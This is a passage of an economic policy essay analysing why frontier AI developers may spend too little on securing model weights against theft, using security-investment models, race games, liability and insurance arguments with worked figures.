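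The same money buys much less protection against the intelligence service of a capable state. Suppose it takes $10 billion to halve the risk, so *α* is 10⁻¹⁰. The first dollar would save the developer only 20 cents, so the developer spends nothing. That dollar would save society as a whole $5, and the best amount for society is about $12.4 billion. This is roughly a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026, and it would still leave the state a 22 percent chance of success. The real cost of defence against states is a separate question that no formula can settle.

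The table varies the cost of the first halving and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost of halving the risk | Developer spends | Best for society | Shortfall | Risk left by the developer | Risk left at society's best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $131 million | $697 million | 81% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| $100 million | $347 million | $2.14 billion | 84% | 11% | 2.2% |
| $1 billion | $414 million | $6.07 billion | 93% | 35% | 7.1% |
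| $10 billion | Nothing | $12.4 billion | 100% | 50% | 22% |
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing | None | 50% | 50% |

The shortfall grows as security becomes more expensive, and then disappears. The developer stops spending when halving the risk costs $2 billion, its own expected loss, but society should stop only at $50 billion, the expected loss of everyone together. Between these figures the developer spends nothing, so the shortfall is the full amount that society should want spent. Above $50 billion, spending nothing is right, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of total loss. A larger external loss would raise that limit in proportion. The specialists who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states were in effect placing defence against those states above the limit. Anyone who argues for intervention to prevent theft by states therefore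 has to show that such defence is very expensive but not hopeless.

Spending nothing means adding nothing to the security the developer already has. The security it buys against criminals also gives some protection against states, but not much in this example. Even if the whole $347 million worked as well against a state as money spent for that purpose, it would lower the state's chance of success only from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

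The example overstates the developer's incentive to protect its model from some thieves. It assumes a private loss of $4 billion whoever the thief is, but a state that used the copy in secret would take hardly any of the developer's sales. With a lower private loss, the developer would stop spending on security sooner.

Gordon and Loeb also analysed the breach function *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), in which, at a vulnerability of 50 percent, every halving costs the same as the first. With this function and a cost of $100 million per halving, the developer spends $379 million and society would want $844 million, so the shortfall is 55 percent instead of 84. At $10 billion per halving, the developer still spends nothing, while society would want $17.9 billion. The shortfall against states is therefore total under both functions, but the size of the shortfall against ordinary thieves depends heavily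 on which function is used, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

Under the second function, a company should spend nothing on security when its vulnerability is very low or very high. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with a loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, an attack is so likely to succeed that an affordable amount of security barely changes the odds. A developer that thinks a determined state would almost certainly get in may reason the same way.

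Some of the risk may also remain no matter how much is spent. Suppose that in the case with the first function and $10 billion per halving, spending could remove at most half of the 50 percent risk. The best amount of spending for society then drops from $12.4 billion to $5.8 billion, and the best amount for the developer stays at zero.

### The 37 percent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb are best known for proving that, with either of their two breach functions, a company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of its expected loss on security. For the simpler function above, the ceiling is 25 percent, and a company should usually spend less than that. The developer facing criminals, for instance, spends about 17 percent of its expected loss of $2 billion.

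This rule applies to the expected loss of whoever makes the decision, so a developer that used it to defend a small security budget would be counting only its own loss. For society, the ceiling is 37 percent of everyone's expected loss. Krutilla and colleagues, summarising the 2015 extension, point out that once the external loss is more than about 1.72 times the private loss, society's ceiling exceeds the company's entire expected loss. In the AI example, the external loss is 24 times the private one. Even against criminals, society would want $2.14 billion spent, which is more than the $2 billion the developer expects to lose. A company acting purely in its own interest would not spend that much, however well informed it was.

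The rule is also less general than it first seemed. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every breach function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He started from the function

*S* = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

in which *b* is the sum that removes the risk completely. When *k* is just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss, and Willemson explained how to adjust the function so that it satisfies all the original assumptions without losing this result. If one drops a technical requirement about smoothness, *k* can be close to 1 and the best spending can approach 100 percent.

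The reason is clearest when *k* is close to 1, because the risk then falls almost in a straight line as spending rises. If a company expects to lose $10 billion and can remove the risk in nearly equal steps for $9 billion, almost every dollar it spends reduces its expected loss by about $1.11, so it should spend nearly all of the $9 billion.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found that the ceiling holds if the breach function is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. Willemson's functions violate this condition because the last dollars before *b* remove an increasing percentage of the remaining risk.

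At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes a fraction of that loss equal to one divided by the remaining expected loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least the same fraction. Let *u* be total spending divided by the remaining expected loss. The original expected loss must then have been at least *e*^*u* times the remaining one, so spending can be at most *u* × *e*^(−*u*) of the original loss. That expression is largest when *u* is 1, so the best level of spending is at most 1/*e* of the original expected loss.

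Lelarge justifies the condition by imagining independent protections that an attacker must get past in turn, each of which cuts the remaining risk by some factor. The independent layers that RAND asks for at its higher security levels are meant to work this way. But the condition may not hold when a thief needs only one of several routes to the weights. If three routes are equally easy, closing two may achieve very little and closing the third a great deal. Additional spending then removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk, and the ceiling may not hold. RAND describes such a case when it warns about a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine.

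Some spending also works by making other defences more effective. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason not to use the Gordon-Loeb model for intelligence about attackers, since the model was built for independent technical controls. A developer's security depends on both kinds of spending, so the model's 37 percent figure is a poor guide to whether the developer has spent enough, even for its own purposes.

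### What nobody has measured

No one knows how vulnerable a frontier developer is, what halving that vulnerability would cost, or how large the loss from a theft would be. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that any function in their two families matches a real case. The figures above therefore cannot show that any actual developer underspends by 84 percent, only which facts one would have to establish to find out.

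The loss is the most disputed of these facts, but with the first breach function, errors about it affect the best level of spending less than one might expect. That spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss. If a theft would cost society $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, a hundred times as much, the best spending against criminals rises about tenfold, to $22 billion. Errors about the cost of security can matter more, because they can change the result from a total shortfall to none. Research on how much particular security measures hinder particular attackers might therefore narrow the disagreement more than another estimate of the loss.

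Using the cost of training as the private loss could greatly overstate what a developer has at stake, because the developer still has its weights after a theft. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, equates the potential loss with the value of the protected information, which works fairly well for information whose value a breach destroys.

### Defences that last for years

Gordon and Loeb treat security as a single decision in a single period, as if the company bought its defences and used them up at once. Real equipment, software and training last longer. Krutilla and colleagues extended the model to a company that faces attacks continuously and owns security assets that gradually lose value. Each year, these assets cost the company the return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, plus the value they lose. Krutilla and colleagues put this annual cost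 at 13 to 53 percent of the assets' price, and say that the range is only illustrative.

This lowers the threshold for spending anything. The first dollar has to save only 13 to 53 cents a year when assets last, compared with more than a dollar in the original model. The developer facing a state saved 20 cents with its first dollar, which is within that range. If it expected to lose $2 billion every year and its annual costs were 13 percent, it would hold about $2.4 billion of security assets. Society would want it to hold about $52 billion, so the shortfall would be 95 percent rather than 100 percent.

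The less favourable assumption may be more accurate. Krutilla and colleagues report that large organisations usually replace computer equipment every three to five years. Equipment that lasts five years loses about 20 percent of its value annually, and any return required on the money adds to the annual cost. The first dollar spent would then cost more each year than the 20 cents it saved, so the developer would again spend nothing. Buildings and isolated networks can last longer and also protect later models, so a developer that plans for the long term has more reason to buy them.

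Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, studied attacks that come in bursts, where each attack makes another more likely for a while. In their calculations, a company that raised its spending after an attack did considerably better than one that followed a fixed plan. This approach requires the company to notice attacks. Companies often notice attacks by criminals, but a state's best operations may go undetected, so a developer that waits for signs of them could fail to raise its spending until after the theft.

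### Rare disasters and large purchases

The formulas assume a risk-neutral company, meaning one that considers a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion equally bad. Gordon and Loeb consider this assumption reasonable for most security decisions but not for immense losses, and they note that a more cautious company would spend more. They also say that their model "is not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or possible catastrophes, which would include a pandemic started with the help of a stolen AI model.

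Using the model for frontier AI therefore stretches it beyond its intended use. The social figures above are more likely too low than too high, at least where security does some good, because people who especially want to avoid a catastrophe would pay more to reduce its likelihood than the reduction saves on average. Caution would also raise the developer's spending if a theft could ruin it. But the developer can lose only what it has, while the public's loss has no such limit, so the gap would remain and may well widen.

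The smooth curve is also a simplification. Gordon and Loeb admit that companies often have to buy security in large pieces, and that their 37 percent result depends on there being no new fixed costs. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adapts the breach function so that it can drop suddenly when a company adopts a new technology. Such drops are likely at the highest levels of security, because isolating a network doesn't protect it until the isolation is complete.

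When a security measure is a single large purchase, the shortfall is all or nothing. Suppose that an isolated network would cut the risk of theft by a state from 50 percent to 10 percent, and that a theft would cause the same losses as before. The network would save the developer $1.6 billion on average and society as a whole $40 billion. If it costs $3 billion, the developer does not buy it and the public gets none of the protection. The public gets all of it if the price is $1 billion, because the developer then saves more than it spends.

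A grant or shared facility that brought the developer's cost below $1.6 billion would therefore be enough in this example, without any legal duty. But the calculation covers only one developer, and a thief who can't get into one company's network may try another's.

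## How rivals' choices affect each developer's security

The calculations so far treated each developer in isolation. Competition can lower developers' spending on security even if a theft would harm nobody outside the industry, because a developer that takes time to secure its systems may see a rival release the next model first. A developer's risk of theft also depends on its rivals' security. A careless company may leak secrets that several companies share, and a well-guarded one may lead thieves to target others instead.

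### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to secure their models or stay lax. The table gives their hypothetical yearly profits in billions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of security and the average loss from theft.

| | Rival is secure | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is secure** | 9 each | Developer 5, rival 12 |
| **Developer is lax** | Developer 12, rival 5 | 8 each |

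If the rival is secure, the developer earns $12 billion by being lax and $9 billion by being secure. If the rival is lax, the developer earns $8 billion by being lax and $5 billion by being secure. The developer therefore earns more by being lax, whatever the rival does. Both companies reason this way and earn $8 billion each, although both would prefer the $9 billion they would earn if both were secure. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule requiring both developers to be secure would raise each one's profit by $1 billion.

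These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that security is worth $1 billion a year, after its cost, to the company that buys it. The second is that security delays new models, and if only one company accepts the delay, business worth $4 billion moves to the other. If both accept it, no business moves.

The table doesn't include outsiders' losses, so competition is a separate cause of underinvestment. A developer without a rival would buy this security for its own benefit. Competition and disregard for outsiders' losses can still add up, since even two secure developers may spend less than the public would want.

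*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version of the race argument for AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its project avoids causing a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of being first.

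Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that lowers *s* a little becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, and their capabilities lie between 0 and *μ*. The enmity *e* runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If *μ* is 2, skill matters more than cutting corners, and two teams take full precautions.

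A disaster in this model is as bad for the winning team as for everyone else, yet the teams still cut corners on safety. A developer whose AI model is stolen bears only part of the harm, so it has even less reason to be careful. Theft could also make a race more dangerous. When all the teams in the model know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and a theft that helped a rival catch up would shrink that lead.

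Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the argument to competing companies and explicitly included security. All three then worked at OpenAI. They argued that drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for them. In the example above, a developer that had to pay for outsiders' losses might value security at more than $4 billion, and would then secure its models whatever its rival did.

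An outcome that is good for both developers may still be bad for the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem: each company acts in its own interest, and the result is one that all of them dislike. But customers benefit from a price war, and they also benefit when developers race to release better models. A rule that slows both companies therefore needs a justification beyond their higher profits, and the most likely one is the loss that theft imposes on outsiders.

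### How much security slows a developer

Now suppose security barely delays new models, so only $0.5 billion of business moves to a lax rival. When one developer is secure and the other is lax, each earns $8.5 billion. Security now raises a developer's earnings from $8.5 billion to $9 billion if its rival is secure, and from $8 billion to $8.5 billion if its rival is lax, so both developers secure their models without any rule. In this game, a developer chooses security whenever security is worth more to it than the business it would lose by being slower.

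The race argument therefore depends on how much security slows the work. The ordinary good practices of SL1 and SL2 should take little time, but RAND's specialists disagreed about how much the access limits at higher levels would hinder research. Former employees' accounts of lax security don't establish how much security slows the work, because a company can be careless without gaining any speed from it. So the second version of the game is more plausible for basic protection, and the first is more plausible for protection against capable states.

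Even a short delay can be expensive. In an earlier example, a new model earned its developer an extra $300 million a month for five months, until competitors caught up, and a theft on release day cost $1.5 billion. If a security measure delays the release by a month while competitors keep to their schedule, the developer loses $300 million. To justify that loss, the measure would have to lower the chance of such a theft by 20 percentage points. A measure that delays the release by one day would have to lower it by only two thirds of a percentage point.

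If competitors also have to wait a month, the developer still gets its five months before they catch up, and avoids most of the cost of the delay. But many of the companies that would catch up are Chinese developers of open-weight models, and an American rule would not apply to them. Some of them would be delayed anyway, because they train on the answers of a rival's model and have to wait for its release.

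Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit this may be false. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that this is often worth more than an early start. In AI, the evidence is mixed. Developers depend on their newest models, so delay is costly, but competitors catch up quickly, which limits what an early start can earn.

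They also give a formula for when a company should cooperate, which here means securing its models. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be secure. In the first version of the game, the developer should be secure if

9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 12*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

Being lax always brings the developer 3 more than being secure, so no amount of trust in its rival is enough to make security the better choice. But suppose important customers leave a developer that is lax when its rival is not, so that being lax alone brings 8.5 instead of 12. The developer should then be secure if it is more than about 86 percent sure that its rival will be. Trust now matters, and so would any evidence one company could give the other about its security.

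Developers also face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. If each stays secure only as long as the other does, a developer that cheats in the first version gains $3 billion once and then loses $1 billion in every later round. Cheating therefore loses money overall if the developer expects more than three further rounds and nobody knows which will be the last. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. A company can also retaliate only if it notices that its rival has become lax, and companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret.

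### Competition among business customers

Competition can also make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer.

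An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the other agencies. Each agency counts these customers as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. If there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and accidents follow the simple breach function from the previous section, each agency aims for about one and a half times the safety level that would be best for the industry.

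The provider's incentive is weaker because its safety training helps every agency, but it must bargain with each one over the price of access and receives only part of the gain. Suppose that it receives half, that the agencies also pay for some training themselves, and that their benefit from the provider's training grows with the square root of its amount. The provider then does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. Stronger competition among the agencies can also reduce total spending on safety, because it lowers the profits that safer models would protect.

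This result has little bearing on the theft of weights, because the agencies pay for safety to avoid accidents that hurt them, and a model still serves them as before after it is copied. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. Nobody in Tsoy's setup loses a race by being careful, so it omits the delay that drives the two-developer game. Tsoy argues that adding more providers would mainly lower their fees, but those providers would not be racing to release models either.

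The model fits some other security failures better. If intruders could read the agencies' confidential data on the provider's servers, the agencies would suffer directly and would pay for protection. The same applies to tampering that causes visible errors, but not to a dormant backdoor.

### When one company's weakness exposes another

A developer may also gain less from its own security when other companies are careless. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this problem among airlines in *Interdependent Security*. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check, but it may also carry bags transferred from other airlines that did not screen them. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the plane through transfers at Frankfurt and London.

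Their numerical example also works for two AI developers if the amounts are read in millions of dollars. An unsecured developer has a 20 percent chance of a breach through its own systems. If its rival is unsecured, it also faces a 10 percent chance of a breach through the rival. A breach costs $1 billion however it happens, and security costs $185 million. Security removes the risk from the developer's own systems but not the risk from the rival.

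If the rival is secure, the developer spends $185 million on security to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. If the rival is not secure, the developer's expected cost is $285 million with security and $280 million without it, so it does not invest. Security is worth less in this case because some of the breaches it prevents would have happened through the rival anyway. Either both developers secure their systems, at a cost of $185 million each, or neither does, at an expected cost of $280 million each.

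What happens depends on the price of security.

| Cost of security for each developer | What the developers do | What would be cheapest for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below $180 million | Both secure | Both secure |
| $180 million to $200 million | Both secure or neither | Both secure |
| $200 million to $280 million | Neither secures | Both secure |
| Above $280 million | Neither secures | Neither secures |

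In the second row, unlike in the race, each developer wants to be secure if the other is. A credible promise from one developer to secure its models can therefore be enough to get the other to do the same. In the third row, each prefers to stay unsecured whatever the other does, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

The problem can grow with the number of companies. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities, a company would pay up to $180 million for security if one other company on the network were unsecured, $118 million if five were, and $70 million if ten were. This is less of a problem for airlines because a bomb can destroy only one plane. An airline would still pay up to about $180 million, however many other airlines were unsecured.

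One AI developer's weights do not contain another's, so a theft at one developer usually leaves its rivals' weights safe. But a cloud provider or contractor that works for several developers could give an attacker a route to all of them. *Dangerous Games* (Fedele and Roner, 2020), a review of research on security spending, describes how the 2013 data breach at Target, an American retailer, involved a small heating company whose technicians connected to Target's network.

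Algorithmic insights are more exposed, because researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs and companies often arrive at similar methods independently. If five developers know the same unpublished method and each has a 10 percent chance of losing it to a spy, the chance that it leaks from at least one of them is 41 percent. A developer that removed its own risk would lower this only to 34 percent. It would also have little commercial reason to try, because a method that all five know gives none of them an advantage over the others. A government that wants to keep the method from a foreign state may still value its secrecy as much as if only one developer knew it.

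Companies may also save money by relying on one another's spending, which economists call free-riding. In a formula that Fedele and Roner use, each company's security also partly protects the others. Suppose a breach costs $100 million and the first $1 million spent on security halves its probability. A company on its own would spend $9 million. If each dollar one company spends protects a second company half as much as it protects the spender, each spends $6 million, although $7.5 million each would be best for them together. With five such companies, each spends $3 million, although about $5.4 million each would be best for the group.

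Free-riding needs a different remedy from the airlines' problem. An airline that starts screening bags makes screening more worthwhile for the others, so a few careful airlines can lead the rest to screen too. But when companies free-ride, a careful company makes security less necessary for the others, who then cut their own security budgets. If one AI developer pays to make a shared supplier safer, the other developers benefit too and could free-ride.

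### Thieves who choose their targets

Security can also harm other companies by diverting thieves to them. Kunreuther and Heal compare burglar alarms advertised by a sign outside the house with alarms that burglars cannot see. The sign diverts burglars to the neighbours, whereas hidden alarms protect the neighbours too, because they make burglary riskier in the whole area.

Suppose a thief will rob one of two equally protected developers, and a theft costs the victim $1 billion. Each developer's expected loss is $500 million. For $100 million, one of them can buy a visible defence that sends the thief to the other. This cuts the buyer's expected loss to zero and raises its rival's to $1 billion. The rival then buys the defence too, and the thief is again equally likely to rob either company. Together they have spent $200 million without preventing any theft.

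This is a prisoner's dilemma in which companies spend too much on security. Fedele and Roner report that Acemoglu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with a more general model, in which an attacker considers each company's defences before choosing a target. Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, likewise concluded that companies overinvest in protection against targeted attacks, such as hacking, and underinvest in protection against untargeted ones, such as viruses.

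Shim also examined Korean survey data from 2007 and 2008. Firms that had experienced targeted attacks invested less in security than firms that had experienced untargeted ones. This does not refute the theory, because a firm can spend less than others and still spend more than would be best for all firms. Attackers may also have picked those firms because they spent little. But there is no sign in the data that targeted firms were trying to outspend one another.

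A company's defences can divert attackers to weaker rivals only if the attackers know which companies are weak. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, consider attackers who know only how well protected companies are on average. More attackers join until the expected reward from an attack no longer exceeds its cost. When one company improves its defences, attacks on the whole group become less profitable and some attackers give up. The other companies benefit without paying, so all of them spend too little.

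A state that wants to steal a frontier model can probably learn a good deal about its targets by probing them, so better security at one AI developer is likely to divert some attacks to others. This is most likely when two companies have models of similar ability and the state needs only one. But a state that wants a particular unreleased model has no substitute, and one with a large enough budget can attack every leading developer at once. In those cases, better security at one company does not make a theft at another more likely.

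Diverting thieves to a rival also does little to close the gap between what developers spend on security and what the public needs. If a defence only moves a theft to another company with an equally capable model, the public faces the same stolen capabilities. The public benefits somewhat if the thief ends up with a weaker model, and most from defences that make theft harder everywhere. Developers who fear becoming the easiest target may therefore spend a great deal on security and still give the public little protection.

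## Why lawsuits, insurance and customers may not close the gap

A developer would consider outsiders' losses if it expected to pay for them. Courts could order it to compensate people harmed by the theft of a model, insurers could charge it more if its security was poor, and customers could switch to a safer competitor. If these pressures were strong enough, the developer would bear those losses itself, and the second premise of the argument for intervention would fail.

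### Damages larger than the company

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that legal liability "directly addresses the core policy problem" of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from the theft of its model would choose the level of security that is best for society, without a regulator having to work out what that level is.

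A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Once damages reach that amount, the company is bankrupt, and any further damage makes no difference to it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell gave the classic account of how this weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI applying the argument to AI. Ball imagines that Anthropic is worth $800 billion when someone uses one of its models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. The company could pay at most 16 cents for each dollar of damage. A precaution that limited the damage to $1 trillion would spare other people $4 trillion but save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

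Baker estimates how much the company saves by taking precautions that make the attack less likely. Baker assumes that a $400 billion judgment would destroy the company, because much of its value is goodwill. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. Baker then uses a formula in which every additional $6 million or so spent on precautions halves the risk. Under that formula, the company would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. This 62 percent shortfall would remain even if courts never made a mistake.

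*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from liability when customers misuse their models. But in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball grants that people who want liability to improve safety and security "have a point".

By contrast, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) found little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money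 after such a loss.

Anthropic's valuation has since risen from about $60 billion in Trout's figures to $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A company worth that much could probably raise $20 billion, although a valuation is not cash and would fall as soon as a large claim arrived.

Ball and Trout disagree less than it seems, because the disaster Ball considers is 250 times as large as the one Trout considers. Trout is probably right about the leading developers if damages are in the tens of billions of dollars, but Ball is right about Anthropic, and probably about its rivals, if damages reach several trillion. Noema magazine gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would exceed Anthropic's June valuation.

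Trout puts more weight on other causes of carelessness: the race for market share, safety research that also benefits competitors, a reputation that the whole industry shares, and overconfident founders. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) weighs the causes differently, naming the judgment-proof problem as one of three main reasons developers underinvest in safety, along with the race and slow regulation. If Trout's guess is right, the threat of a $20 billion judgment might not change managers' behavior either, which would weaken the case for relying on lawsuits.

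### Proving that the developer caused the harm

The theft in the earlier worked model cost outsiders $96 billion. A developer as valuable as Anthropic might be able to pay that much, so the main obstacle to recovering losses of this size is winning the lawsuit.

Suing the thief is often impractical. *Private versus Social Incentives in Cybersecurity* (Kobayashi, 2005) notes that cyberattackers are hard to identify and often judgment-proof. Foreign states are usually immune from such suits. The victim could sue the developer instead. But if a gang used a stolen model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to show that the gang used this developer's model and not a free one, that the attack would have failed without it, and that the thief obtained the copy because the developer was careless. The court would also have to hold the developer responsible for someone else's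 crime. Courts are often reluctant to do this, though less so when the crime is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against.

The hospital can't get most of the evidence, which is on the gang's computers or in the developer's files. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers disclose too little about their precautions for anyone to establish liability properly after harm occurs.

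Carelessness is also hard to define. Under negligence law, companies pay only for harm they caused by taking too little care. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that this approach suits these models better than stricter rules, partly because it takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. But courts tend to compare a company's precautions with the best practice in its industry, according to Trout. If every developer spends too little on security, one that does as much as its rivals may owe nothing.

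The usual standard of proof in civil cases makes it especially hard to hold developers liable for thefts by strong attackers. A victim generally has to show that better security would more likely than not have prevented the theft. Suppose a measure would have cut a state's chance of stealing a model from 50 percent to 30 percent. It would have stopped only two in five of the thefts that succeed without it, so any given theft would probably have happened anyway, and a court applying the standard strictly would award nothing. Yet if a theft causes a social loss of $100 billion, the measure reduces the expected loss by $20 billion.

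The table shows how the chance of having to pay for outsiders' losses affects the developer in the worked model. A theft costs the developer $4 billion and outsiders $96 billion, and the table assumes that the developer can pay the outsiders in full if it loses in court. Halving the risk of theft costs $100 million when the threat is criminals and $10 billion when it is a capable state.

| Chance that the developer has to pay | Spending against criminals | Spending against a state |
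|---|---|---|
| None | $347 million | Nothing |
| 10% | $725 million | Nothing |
| 25% | $1.08 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 100% (best for society) | $2.14 billion | $12.4 billion |

Liability would help against criminals even if courts were unreliable, since a 10 percent chance of having to pay damages doubles the developer's spending on security. Against a state, liability has no effect until that chance exceeds one in six. The chance is probably lowest for thefts by states, because these often stay secret and victims cannot sue over a theft they never hear about.

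Liability is weaker still when harm appears long after the decision that caused it. Trout cites the example of asbestos. Workers breathed in the dust in the 1950s and 1960s, but the costliest lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies no longer existed. A backdoor that stays dormant until a war could raise the same problem, and the managers who saved money on security may have left long before anyone finds it.

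Suing over a lost national lead is even harder. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable", meaning that nobody can sue over them or collect the money. Weil is thinking mainly of human extinction, after which no courts would remain. If a rival state's army gained from a stolen model, courts would still exist, but no particular citizen could show a loss, and there is no agreed way to price the higher risk of losing a war.

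One remedy is for courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. If a petty criminal stole a developer's model weights, for example, a court could also make the developer pay for the risk that a state would have stolen them. But the court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and billions of dollars would depend on that estimate.

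### What insurers could enforce

Insurance can turn a distant liability into a yearly bill. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of cover and faces a 3 percent risk each year of a theft that uses up all of it. The insurer has to charge at least $60 million a year. If better security lowers the risk to 2 percent, the premium can fall to $40 million, so the developer gains from any measure that achieves this for less than $20 million a year. The effect is greatest for a company that could not have paid the $2 billion itself, or whose managers would otherwise dismiss such a small risk.

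To set the right premium, the insurer has to assess the developer's security. Trout describes American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts its premiums based on the results. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with multi-factor authentication, one of the measures at RAND's SL1. An insurer of AI developers could likewise require the measures at SL3.

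Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. If courts rarely make developers pay for harm that thieves cause with stolen models, a theft costs the insurer little, so the insurer has little reason to inspect a developer's security. A developer also has little reason to insure against damages it would escape by going bankrupt. Trout therefore thinks developers would insure adequately against catastrophes only if the law required it.

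Current insurance policies leave out much of what makes theft by a state dangerous. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a foreign army used a stolen model to shut down a power grid, the insurer could refuse to pay under both the war and infrastructure exclusions. Disputes over what an exclusion covers can also take years to resolve. After NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russia, spread around the world in 2017, insurers of the drug company Merck argued that its losses fell under a war exclusion. The $1.4 billion dispute was not settled until 2024.

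Insurers also lack the data to price this risk, because they usually rely on records of past losses and no useful record exists for thefts of frontier models. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. The premium would be 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 percent for ordinary cyber insurance. Trout expects that developers would find no cover much above $500 million, which is half a percent of the social loss in the worked model.

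An insurer that cannot tell secure developers from insecure ones may base its premiums on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and line of business, in which case better security earns no discount. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that insurers can still refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections, and that even crude premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast.

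The record of cyber insurance only partly supports Trout's argument. In 2017, WannaCry caused about $60 million of insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. The low payouts show that insurers protected themselves, partly through exclusions and payout limits, but not that they made their customers harder to attack. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information.

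Nuclear power is a more encouraging case, but the industry acted only after an accident. The operator of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards the American nuclear industry, whose members had all suffered from the public reaction, set up its own inspection body and a jointly owned insurer. The secret theft of a model would cause no public reaction that could push AI developers to do the same.

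### What customers can see, and what they will pay for

In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security suffers from a problem the economist George Akerlof had described in the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for good ones. Owners of good cars then stop selling them, and mostly bad cars are left for sale.

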